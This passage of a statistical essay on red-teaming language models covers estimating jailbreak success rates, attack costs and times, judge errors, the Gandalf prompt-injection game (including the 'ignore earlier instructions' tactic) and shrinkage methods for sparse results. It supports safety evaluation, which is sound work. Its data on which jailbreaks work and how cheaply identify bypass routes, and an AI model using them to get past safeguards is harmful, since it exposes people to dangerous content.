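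$$A_N \approx 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

where $a$ is the first parameter of the beta distribution. With $a = 0.1$, as in the middle row of the table, ten times as many attempts reduce the share of unbroken requests by only a fifth. With $a = 1$, they reduce it by nine tenths.

The test used 159 harmful requests, three attacks, two models and two judges. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Plugging each request's raw rate into the formula for repeated attempts gave an average error of 12 points. They also found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the 15th. A team that ranks attack types by single attempts could therefore defend against the wrong one.

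A sparse cell has far less data than these 15,900 trials (100 attempts on each of 159 requests), and the average error grew to 2.9 points when only 40 requests were available. The formula also predicts that every request will eventually succeed, because a beta distribution gives no request a success rate of exactly zero. If some requests can never succeed, the predictions for very large numbers of attempts will be too high.

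### Cost and time

If persistence breaks many prompts, it makes sense to measure how much an attacker needs. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from FAR.AI, estimates this in dollars. The team combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer, and ran them against leading models in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They set a much higher bar than one success, counting only "universal" jailbreaks, which work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain.

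Each combination of attack, model and domain first got eight requests. If at least four succeeded, it got 24 new ones, and if at least half of those succeeded, it went on to all 72 requests in the domain. Eight trials are far too few to estimate a rate, but they work well as a screen. An attack with a true rate of 75% passes it 97% of the time and one with a rate of 10% only 0.5% of the time. (The final 72 include the 32 requests from the earlier stages, so a little selection bias remains.)

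| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert attacks (of 500) | Cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Timm and colleagues describe the spread as more than a hundredfold. The two lower figures are the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The two upper ones are bounds from a model of a careful attacker, who screens each attack on eight requests and confirms the survivors on 103. The expected cost is

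$$c\,\big[\,8+\bar s\,(103-8)\,\big]\times\frac{V}{\sum_v w_v}\times r$$

Here $c$ is the average price of one attempt, $\bar s$ the average chance of passing the screen, $V$ the number of attacks, and $w_v$ the chance that attack $v$ passes both stages. The last factor, $r$, raises the cost when the successful attacks are near-duplicates. If no attack succeeds, Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to set the sum to about 3.

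The bound therefore depends heavily on how much testing they did. Twice as many failed attacks would have doubled it without any change to the model. They give the same bound, $14,200, for every model and domain without a successful attack, even though the models' prices differ, so it can't be used to rank the two models that resisted every attack. The measured gap between the two models that were successfully attacked is about fivefold. The hundredfold spread is best read as a minimum for this set of attacks.

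The formula also includes the average chance that an attack works, $\sum_v w_v/V$, which the security view sets aside. This average matters for weaknesses that nobody has found yet, because attackers have to search for them. If only one of 576 cells works, and it works every time, an attacker who tries the cells in random order needs about 288 tries on average to find it. Once somebody publishes the combination, everyone else needs only one try, and the average stops mattering.

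Cost also depends on the attacker's skill. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's. The model's price matters too, so a price cut would make a model look weaker even if its safeguards stayed the same. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that the figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools. It also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain tested, but the technical report found no universal jailbreak for that model in biology.

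Other testers measure how long a jailbreak takes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies says that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Davies attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting against particular kinds of misuse. A single time for the whole model would hide that thirtyfold gap. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and each figure also depends on what the team already knew. In another example, the team jailbroke one model in ten minutes with a public attack it had used before, while a model released six months later took over seven hours.

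### Failures too rare to count

Some failures are so rare that even a thorough search may find none. At a rate of one in 100,000, a team needs about 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) addresses this problem by making the failure common, measuring its rate under those conditions, and calculating the original rate from the result.

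Their method needs two versions of a model, such as one from before and one from after safety training. The difference between the versions' word-by-word probabilities shows what the training changed. By reversing that change and exaggerating it in steps, they produce a model that fails often. They choose how far to go with a scan that needs no verdicts from a judge, and then label about 1,000 responses at that setting. The probabilities of the failing responses also show how quickly the failure rate changes with each step. If the rate at the amplified setting is $P_*$, the slope of its logarithm is $s$, and the target model is $d$ steps away, the estimate is

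$$\hat P = P_*\,e^{-sd}$$

In one of their examples, 124 of 1,024 amplified responses failed, and the safer model was 5.5 steps away. The safer model's failure rate would be about one in 55,000 if the slope were 1.6, say, but about one in 18,000 if it were 1.4. An error of just 0.2 in the slope therefore changes the estimate about threefold.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 estimates against direct counts, some from hundreds of thousands of trials, and 37 were within a factor of three. The method worked for rates down to about one in 100,000. Among the misses, one was too low by a factor of about eight and another was too high by a factor of five. Every test used one small model, Qwen3-8B, and the failures were insecure code, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for jailbreaks. The method also requires access to both versions, which a developer has but an outside red team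 usually doesn't.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many responses a prompt will produce before the first unsafe one. It treats this as a survival problem, in which a prompt that produces nothing unsafe within the sampling budget is like a patient who is still alive when a trial ends, since the event may come later. The method gives each new prompt a lower bound $L$, with the aim that the first unsafe response comes at attempt $L$ or later for, say, 90% of prompts. If every response independently had a 1% chance of being unsafe, the best such bound would be 11 attempts, although the average wait would be 100.

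The guarantee holds even when attempts on the same prompt depend on each other, as they do when an attacker learns from refusals. But the prompts must be a random sample from the population of interest, and the team has to set each prompt's budget before seeing its responses. The guarantee also needs many prompts. Even in the best case, with 1,000 calibration prompts and 95% confidence, the guaranteed 90% drops to about 75%. Ten prompts are too few for any guarantee, so a sparse cell can't support a useful bound of this kind on its own.

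### Limits of an existence proof

A reported success is proof only if it is real, and automated judges sometimes mark failed attacks as successes. Timm and colleagues found that their judge did this for 2.3% of unsuccessful attacks. At that rate, 100 attacks on a perfectly safe model would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one false success. In a random sample of 100 attacks on GPT-5.5 that they checked, the judge had reported two successes, and both were false. Someone therefore has to read the response before a team treats it as proof.

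Genuine successes may also be too common to distinguish one model from another. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers got past major chatbots' safeguards within five turns of conversation. Davies's team had broken every model it tried. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two models, but it left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, so a more determined attacker might still succeed. If every model has some weakness, finding one doesn't show that a model is worse than its rivals, or that a patch failed. Teams can compare models by their number of successes only if they search equally hard in each.

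Repair time is also limited, so a team with 30 confirmed weaknesses and time to fix five needs to know how much harm each could do, how reliably it works and how easily an attacker would find it. One success in each cell can be good evidence about the harm, but it is very weak evidence about the other two.

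## The case for fixing the measurement first

The methods so far all start from a table of successes and trials and assume that a success means the same thing in every cell. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons often violate this assumption, and that no treatment of sampling noise can correct for the violation.

They set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the true rates must be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one wouldn't show that the new drug is better, however large the trial. A red team makes the same mistake if it compares a cell that allows 50 attempts per request with one that allows a single attempt. The second condition, measurement validity, is that the observed rates must measure the true rates. This requires base prompts that represent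 the harm and a judge that can identify it.

The first condition is hard to meet across harm categories. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that benchmark designers rarely try to make prompts equally difficult in each category, so a model may get easy prompts on adult content and hard ones on hate speech. A higher rate for adult content could then reflect only that difference in difficulty. Comparing categories does make sense if each category's prompts are a sample of what real users send, because the rates then measure how often the model misbehaves in practice. Comparing attack types within a category is safer if every attack uses the same base prompts.

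### How a judge can create a weak cell

Let TPR be the judge's true positive rate, the share of real successes it counts as successes, and FPR its false positive rate, the share of failed attacks it counts as successes. For a cell with true rate $p$,

$$\text{expected observed rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$$

Suppose two cells both have a true rate of 2% and the judge's TPR is 90% in both. In the first cell, the prompts are in plain English and the FPR is 5%, so the expected observed rate is 6.7%. In the second cell, a transformation produces garbled responses, which raise the FPR to 15% and the expected observed rate to 16.5%.

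Nobody could tell these rates apart with ten trials per cell, but with 1,000 the gap is about seven standard errors, and the team would confidently report a weak spot that doesn't exist. More trials make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Partial pooling and corrections for multiple tests don't help either, because the transformation does produce more success verdicts.

False positives distort the measured rate most in safe cells, where nearly every response is a chance for the judge to make one. A judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But its true positive rate and false positive rate are 76% and 16% on one system and 90% and 30% on the other, so the expected observed attack success rates are 46% and 60%.

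They also cite a real case, from another team's results, in which changing the judge reversed which model looked more vulnerable to a jailbreak. With a rule-based judge, the jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, it was 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

### Prompts that break no rule

If the prompts in a cell ask for nothing harmful, the cell's attack success rate doesn't measure successful attacks, even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a benchmark by Chu and colleagues, which has ten prompts for each of 16 categories taken from AI companies' usage policies. Its adult content prompts include a request for tips on using adult dating apps. In some categories, prompts sent without any attack were counted as successful 80% to 94% of the time.

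For the political activities category, they compared all ten prompts with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They found that answering one prompt would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many prompts ask whether the model *can* do something forbidden, such as help build an AI system for political lobbying, and a model can truthfully say yes without doing it.

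Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and treated them as a failure to enforce the policy. But a model that refused the one clear violation, as Llama 3 did, and answered the other nine prompts would score 90%. The earlier finding that 83% of plain requests to Llama 2 succeeded at least once in 50 tries used the same 160 prompts, so some of those successes were probably answers to harmless questions.

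This check takes perhaps an hour for ten prompts, and it also shows how little data some cells contain. Without the borderline and harmless prompts, the political activities category has one prompt left, and sampling it repeatedly would not make it representative.

### The same responses under different judges

Judges can disagree enough to reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests each, and scored the results with three judges: a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a language model following written scoring instructions. The table shows three of the eight attacks, with results combined across models.

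| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third. With 150 cases, the Wilson intervals for its highest and lowest rates are roughly 92% to 98% and 1% to 7%, so sampling error can't explain the gap. The content of the responses can explain it. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, but they don't provide any help either. A heatmap based on refusal phrases would therefore show translation as the model's worst weakness.

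The study has no independent human labels for individual responses, so it can't give each judge's error rates. Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. That reversal is a failure of the first condition rather than the second.

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in Garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner. They ran 25 of its attack categories against three models, collected about 23,000 responses, and compared the results of Garak's mostly rule-based checks with a language model's verdicts. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories, including more than half of responses in six of those and 97% in the category called "misleading".

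To find out which was right, Erez and colleagues used a second language model as a referee. Over the 22 unstable categories, its verdicts matched those of Garak's checks 72% of the time and those of the first language model 89% of the time. Agreement rose from 21% to 95% for malware requests, but only from 72% to 74% for encoding attacks. They conclude that a reported success rate can shift by up to 33 points in either direction. That margin is the share of verdicts that the referee's verdicts contradicted, so a shift that large occurs only if all the errors raise the rate or all lower it.

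The referee makes mistakes too. It agreed with a human annotator on 93% of 200 responses, but seven of its 14 errors were false positives on encoding attacks and a similar category that uses terminal control codes, where it counted partial decoding as success. The 200 responses cover 25 categories, or about eight per category, so the data for checking the referee are also sparse.

Harm categories can reduce judges' accuracy as much as attacks do. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. They then applied eight judges from those papers to identical responses. For an attack that adds an optimized string of characters to the prompt, they used 520 responses each from Llama 2 and Llama 3, and one author labelled all 1,040. The human labels gave success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, while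 the judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.21 to 0.81.

Two automated judges ranked Llama 2 and Llama 3 in opposite orders. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark put the attack success rate at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, but the difference wasn't significant after Holm's correction. OpenAI's moderation tool put the rates at 3.5% and 7.7%, and that difference remained significant. The classifier had missed 16 of the 26 attacks on Llama 3 that were labelled successful, 14 of them on misinformation. The moderation tool had flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator didn't count as successes, mostly refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. If a team split these results by harm category, the classifier would understate Llama 3's risk on misinformation, and the moderation tool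 would overstate it on weapons.

A judge's total can also be roughly right by accident. The moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 successes the annotator labelled and flagged 45 other responses that the annotator had not labelled as successes, so its overall rate was 5.6%, close to the annotator's 4.6%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel in the total, but they fall in different cells and would distort a breakdown.

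The largest set of human labels comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which covers 6,642 responses from four models and five ways of prompting them. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four published judges were on average only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the harm category. This overstates their error in ordinary use, because annotators saw only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right.

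But a success rate counts exactly these flagged responses. By the paper's counts, annotators found 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, or 22%. (The text swaps the two percentages.) Success rates were especially inflated for attacks that sample many responses and keep the one a judge scores highest, because this also selects for responses the judge scores too high by mistake.

The human labels in these studies don't all use the same definition of a successful attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Wan and colleagues use a similar rule for weapons and hacking but require a plausible harmful effect for fake news. A judge's TPR and FPR depend on the definition used, so a team has to choose a written definition before it can measure the judge.

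### When attackers choose the cells

Even with a perfect judge, a table can mislead because testers choose which attacks to try and where. Skilled testers may prefer certain attack types, and most testers move to subtler methods when simple ones fail. A subtle attack may then have a low success rate only because testers mostly used it against strong defences.

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) studied this with an online game from the security company Lakera, in which players try to make a model reveal a password. Players have to enter the correct password to advance, so the game needs no judge to decide whether they succeeded. The researchers randomly assigned each player one of three tasks for the model (general chat, summarizing text, or talking only about wizards), one of three OpenAI models, and an order for the three middle defences. They collected about 280,000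 prompts from some 15,000 players.

Randomization makes those defences comparable, but the players still chose their own attacks. Pfister and colleagues therefore adjust the rate for each attack type $a$ in each task $s$:

$$\text{adjusted rate}(a,s)=\sum_d P(\text{success}\mid a,d,s)\;P(d\mid s)$$

Here $d$ is a combination of defence and model. As in poststratification, the formula averages the attack's success rates against these combinations, using the same weights for every attack type. The result estimates how often the attack would succeed if the researchers told players which attack to use. After adjustment, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions worked about 50% of the time in the summarizing task and 20% in general chat. This makes sense because a summarizing model should treat the player's text as material rather than as instructions.

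The adjustment needs data on every attack type against every combination, and sparse cells can't supply that. Pfister and colleagues had to leave out the strongest defence. For attacks that disguise the prompt, they could adjust for the defence but not for the model. Where players had never tried an attack against a defence, the paper's interval for the success rate runs from 0% to 100%.

Two other limits matter for a red team. The analysis uses only the last prompt in each session, so a player who fails 20 times and then succeeds contributes one success and no failures. The results therefore aren't success rates per attempt. The adjustment also doesn't account for player skill. If better players prefer a certain attack type, that type will look stronger than it would if beginners used it.

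A red team can avoid much of this by assigning cells at random. Each tester gets a list of combinations and a fixed number of attempts for each, and records free exploration separately. Assigned testing limits creativity somewhat, so it makes sense to do free exploration as well.

### Correcting for the judge

People who favour statistical modelling reply that judge error is one more thing to estimate. Solving the judge formula for $p$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

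$$\hat p=\frac{\text{observed rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Applied to the two example cells, it returns 2% for both. The team estimates the TPR and FPR from responses that people have checked.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends correcting for the judge's precision, the share of attacks it labels successful that really were. On 596 human-labelled responses, a trained classifier had a precision of 0.835 and detected 97% of the real successes. Three language-model judges had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94 but detected between 6% and 65% of the real successes. Multiplying an observed rate by precision removes the false successes, but it doesn't add back the real successes the judge missed, which would be 94% of them for the worst of these judges.

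A judge's precision also doesn't carry over between cells, because it depends on the cell's true attack success rate. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% has a precision of 95% where half the attacks work and 27% where 2% do. A team that measured precision on strong attacks and applied it to every cell would barely correct the estimates for cells where attacks rarely work, which need correction most.

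The Rogan-Gladen correction avoids both problems but needs many human labels. Suppose people check 50 failed attacks in a cell where the true attack success rate is 2% and the judge's FPR is 5%. The standard error of the estimated FPR is about 3 percentage points, which gives the corrected rate a standard error of at least 3.6 points, however many unchecked trials the team adds. Reducing the corrected rate's standard error to one point would take labels for about 630 failed attacks per cell, or more than 360,000 across 576 cells.

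With few labels or few trials, the corrected rate can be impossible. A cell with no successes in ten trials and an FPR of 5% gets a corrected rate of about −6%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product and film recommendations, tried to correct its results separately for each catalogue. One catalogue had only three human labels for estimating specificity (1 − FPR), and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero.

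Estimating one TPR and FPR for the whole table takes less work than estimating them for each cell, but it can make comparisons between cells worse. The two example cells are equally safe, but if the team uses an average FPR of 10% for both, the corrected rates are −4% and 8%. The correction widens the gap between them from 9.8 to 12.3 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains why correcting two models' results with shared judge error rates can mislead. The correction divides by $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$, so any mismatch between the shared error rates and the real ones causes a larger error when the judge is weaker. In simulations with a $J$ of 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on another, the shared correction gave a more biased comparison than no correction. Fiedler then compared two models' answers to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark.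 Two judges had a $J$ of 0.09 and 0.18 on one model's answers but 0.38 and 0.53 on the other's. In one comparison, the shared correction ranked the models in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's $J$ and the difference between models before trusting a corrected comparison. A red team would need to do the same for each attack type and transformation.

### Pooling the correction

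Correcting the judge's errors separately for each cell takes too many labels, and a single shared correction can be badly wrong. This is again the choice between no pooling and complete pooling. The natural compromise is to partially pool the judge's error rates.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the statistical toolkit for fixing the measurement. Its framework, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a Bayesian regression in which a score depends on both the response and the grader. The regression can include terms for the grader, the model under test, and each combination of the two. The combination terms would reveal a grader that favours its own model family. The framework partially pools the individual graders' effects, separately for humans and automated graders. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* presents it as a way to assess the autograder and answer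 the research question in one analysis. The examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but don't show how well it works on real red-team results.

A red team could add a term for each combination of judge and transformation, but a simple shift in log-odds describes false positives badly. In the second example cell, the judge raises the rate from 2% to 16.5%. The same shift in log-odds would raise a true rate of 50% to 91%, while the judge formula gives 52.5%. It is better to put the formula itself in the regression. Each cell's true rate then comes from its harm category, attack type and transformation, as in the earlier multilevel model, and each transformation $t$ has its own error rates, drawn from a shared distribution:

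$$\text{logit}(\text{FPR}_t)\sim N(m,\,s^2)$$

The TPR gets the same treatment. Checked responses then provide direct evidence about the judge, and every cell's interval includes the uncertainty about the judge's errors.

Like other shrinkage methods, this correction can pull unusual cases too far toward the average. Suppose the judge's FPR averages 5% across transformations, and the team's prior is worth 40 checked failures. On one unusual transformation the FPR is really 30%, and the judge wrongly flags three of the ten failures that people check. The pooled estimate of its FPR is (2 + 3)/(40 + 10), or 10%. A cell there with a true rate of 2% has an expected observed rate of about 31%, and the correction lowers it only to about 27%. If nobody checks any responses for that transformation, the team can't tell from the data whether a high observed rate comes from successful attacks or from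 the judge's errors.

It therefore matters which responses humans label, and disagreement between judges is an easy way to choose them. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and the other 112 contained 39 of the 48 labelled successes. Humans could check every contested response and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This would take far fewer human verdicts than checking everything. The random sample is necessary because all eight judges can make the same mistake.

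## When does pooling hide a real weak spot?

Suppose a cell has a true rate of 60%, and four of its five trials succeed. With the earlier prior, which has a mean of 15% and counts as much as ten trials, partial pooling gives an estimate of (1.5 + 4)/(10 + 5), or about 37%. The 95% interval runs from about 15% to 61%, so it barely includes the true rate. Even five successes in five trials would give an estimate of only 43%. Over many repeats of the five trials, the pooled estimate's typical error is 31 percentage points, compared with 22 for the raw rate.

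For a cell with a true rate of 15%, the same shrinkage cuts the typical error from 16 points to 5. If the prior is right, shrinkage improves the estimates for about 88% of cells with five trials, and only about 1% of five-trial cells are weak ones whose estimates get worse.

Supporters of pooling can also defend the 37% estimate. If the prior is right, a table of 576 cells will contain about six cells with four successes in five attempts, and their true rates will average 37%. Only about one cell in 900 will have a true rate of 60% or more, so a team that believed every raw rate of 80% would usually be misled. The dispute is therefore about whether the weak cell comes from the same distribution as the rest.

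### Where exchangeability fails

Exchangeability fails when the team knows something in advance that sets a cell apart. A new encoding that the model's filter can't decode should have a higher success rate than older ones, and a harm category with its own safeguard should have a lower one. Using the same prior for every cell ignores this knowledge.

Safety training can also create such differences. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares those two models with a later version, Fable 5.1. In results split by attack family, the success rate for criminal and economic harms reached 15.7% on Fable 5.1, up from 0.5% on Fable 5, while the overall rate for child safety hardly changed, from 5.15% to 5.02%. If a team had used the old 0.5% as a prior worth ten trials, two successes in ten trials on the new version would have given an estimate of only 10%. Languages can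 differ too. Ford and colleagues found that two models' ranking in English didn't hold in Spanish.

A few extreme cells among many safe ones cause a different problem, because one smooth distribution describes neither group well. Suppose 57 cells have a true rate of 5% and three have 60%. A beta prior with the same mean and variance carries as much weight as about four trials. It gives an estimate of 48% for a cell with four successes in five trials, and 15% for a cell with one in five. If the team knew the two rates and how many cells had each, the estimates would be 60% and 6%. The single prior therefore pulls the weak cells too far toward the overall mean and doesn't pull the safe ones down enough.

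### Using what the team already knows

When the team knows why cells differ, it can add the reason to the model as a predictor, which moves each cell's estimate towards the rate predicted for similar cells. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, measured how much this helps on a benchmark where they knew every answer. They estimated one language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from a 10% sample, about 27 questions per type.

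Pooling towards a common average barely improved on the raw rates. Most of the gain came from grouping related tasks and from using predictors, such as how often earlier models had answered the same questions correctly. With that predictor and the grouping, the typical error fell from 8.2 to 5.9 points. Pooling alone would probably help more with five trials per cell, but the result suggests that a red team should record how well its prompts worked against earlier models.

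Their results also show that a predictor's accuracy on single questions is a poor guide to its value. Two earlier models' answers correlated about equally with the target model's, at 0.31 and 0.33. But one was a mathematics specialist, whose average scores were misleading for other kinds of task, so it helped much less until the researchers grouped the tasks.

Fitting a separate model to each group of cells is a cruder remedy. Suppose a developer trained a defence on only some cells, and the average attack success rate is 5% in those cells and 40% in the untrained ones. If an untrained cell has two successes in five trials, its estimate would be 17% under a prior centred on the trained cells' average and 40% under the untrained group's own prior, with each prior worth ten trials. The drawback is that fewer cells are available to estimate each prior. The team should also choose the groups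 before it sees the results, because otherwise it could exempt any unusual cell from shrinkage by putting it in its own group.

### Leaving room for surprises

Predictors can't help with a weak spot that nobody expected, but a mixture prior, like the one Tironi and colleagues used, allows for one. If 95% of cells follow the usual prior and 5% follow a beta distribution with a mean of 60% and the same weight of ten trials, the estimate for the cell with four successes in five is 53%. The estimate for a cell with one success in five stays at 17%.

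The result depends on the assumed share of weak cells. The first cell's result would be 43% with a share of 1% and 62% with a share of 20%. The table may provide little evidence about which share is right, because Tironi and colleagues found that five trials per task were too few to reveal a second component. The team may have to take the share from earlier tests of similar models.

Heavy-tailed priors make extreme rates more plausible without a separate group of weak cells. Let $x$ be a cell's observed log-odds, $v$ its error variance, $m$ the prior centre and $\tau$ the prior's standard deviation. If $x$ is far above $m$, the estimate moves down by roughly

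| Prior | Movement towards the centre |
|---|---|
| Normal | $\frac{v}{v+\tau^2}(x-m)$, which keeps growing with distance |
| Double exponential | $\sqrt2\,v/\tau$, however far away the cell is |
| Cauchy | $2v/(x-m)$, which shrinks with distance |

The Cauchy distribution has no standard deviation, so the team sets its width separately. For a cell with 16 successes in 20 trials, a centre at 15% and $\tau = 1$, the estimates are about 66% with the normal prior, 72% with the double exponential and 77% with the Cauchy. With only five trials, $v$ is so large that the double exponential's limit on how far the estimate can move towards the centre is no smaller than the distance the normal prior moves it, so the double exponential gives the cell no protection. This remedy therefore works best for cells with a moderate number of trials.

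Efron and Morris proposed a method called limited translation, which limits how far pooling can move a cell's estimate from its raw rate. The team uses the pooled estimate if it is within the limit, and otherwise moves the raw rate toward it by the maximum distance. Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester (2009), in *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators*, extended this to cells measured on several quantities at once. They showed that it has lower expected error than ordinary hierarchical estimates when the true value is far from the overall average.

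The next table compares the options for five trials per cell. The limit is one standard error at the overall rate, which is 16 points. "Ordinary cells" have true rates that follow the original beta prior.

| Estimate | Result for 4 in 5 | Typical error, ordinary cells | Typical error, a cell at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 80% | 15.2 points | 21.9 points |
| Partial pooling | 37% | 8.8 points | 30.9 points |
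| Mixture, 5% weak cells | 53% | 9.2 points | 25.1 points |
| Pooling, limited to 16 points | 64% | 9.8 points | 24.6 points |

Limiting how far pooling can move a cell's estimate keeps 88% of pooling's reduction in squared error and removes most of the extra error for the weak cell. But if the beta prior is right, cells with four successes in five attempts have an average true success rate of 37%, so reporting 64% brings back much of the winner's curse.

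The simplest safeguard is to print both rates with the count, such as "4 of 5, raw 80%, pooled 37%". Readers can see from the 43-point gap that the pooled figure comes mostly from other cells, and those who doubt the prior can still see the possible weak spot.

### Evidence from small subgroups

Pooling does better in the "ordinary cells" column partly because the true rates there follow the same prior that the pooled estimate uses. Published simulations can have the same flaw. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) compares ways to estimate results for small groups of pupils in educational tests. Heavy shrinkage looked very accurate in cells with three or fewer pupils, but according to the paper this was largely because the simulation had put those cells' true means near the overall mean.

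Real data are more convincing. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from identical Phase III drug trials that shrunken subgroup estimates can predict better than standard ones. Identical trials are a fair test because the second provides new data on the same subgroups.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) tested pooling on ordinary prediction systems in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. Their first dataset came from diabetes patients in 130 US hospitals. They trained a model to predict which patients would soon be readmitted, and used 73,988 other admissions as the ground truth. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 and estimated six performance measures for 32 combinations of race, age and gender. Nearly half of these groups had fewer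 than 25 patients in a sample, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80.

Their regression predicts each group's result $Z_a$ from its race, age and gender, a few clinical averages and a separate term for the group itself. It chooses the coefficients $\theta$ that minimize

$$\sum_a \frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\left(\theta_0+\theta\cdot\phi^a-Z_a\right)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$$

where $\phi^a$ lists the group's features and $\sigma_a^2$ is the sampling variance of $Z_a$. With $\lambda = 0$, the separate terms let the regression reproduce every raw result. As $\lambda$ grows, all the estimates move towards one average. Cross-validation chooses a value in between.

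Herlihy and colleagues report the error reductions in charts and words. The regression estimates were substantially more accurate than the raw ones, with a "particularly dramatic" improvement in groups of 25 or fewer. The simpler James-Stein and empirical Bayes estimates did about as well, though the regression tended to be best in small groups. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and had about the right coverage.

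These averages over groups don't show whether the worst-served group gained. The second dataset, 4,282 recordings of 105 speakers transcribed by five commercial speech-recognition systems, gives some reason for concern. Black men had the highest error rates and white women the lowest, and the regression moved both groups' estimates towards the average. This made the systems look better for Black men than they did in the raw results.

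The researchers also used goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether adding terms to a regression improves its fit more than chance would. When they treated every recording as independent, the tests supported an interaction between race and gender, with p-values below 0.001. When they first averaged each speaker's recordings, separate effects of race and gender were enough. A red team that treats repeated samples of one prompt as independent could make the same mistake and conclude that a cell is too unusual to pool.

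The tests can miss real differences and flag false ones. They found no differences between groups in the share of readmitted patients that the hospital model missed, but Herlihy and colleagues attribute this to small samples and don't conclude that the groups were equal. In one of four artificial datasets they built, only the number of diagnoses mattered, yet the test for an interaction between age and race gave a p-value below 0.001. A significant interaction is therefore a reason to look more closely at a cell, but it doesn't prove that the cell is different.

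### Borrowing from another model

A team with few trials on a new model may want to use results from an older one. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how well such results carry over. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, using different random seeds. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in different orders, for a total of 150 models with a billion parameters each. Every model responded to 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each, and a judge recorded how often it didn't refuse.

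| What two models share | Correlation of success rates across prompts | Best attack template stays best |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, new order of safety training | 0.984 | 67% of pairs |
| Same data, new pretraining run | 0.811 | 27% of pairs |
| Neither data nor pretraining run | 0.779 | not reported |

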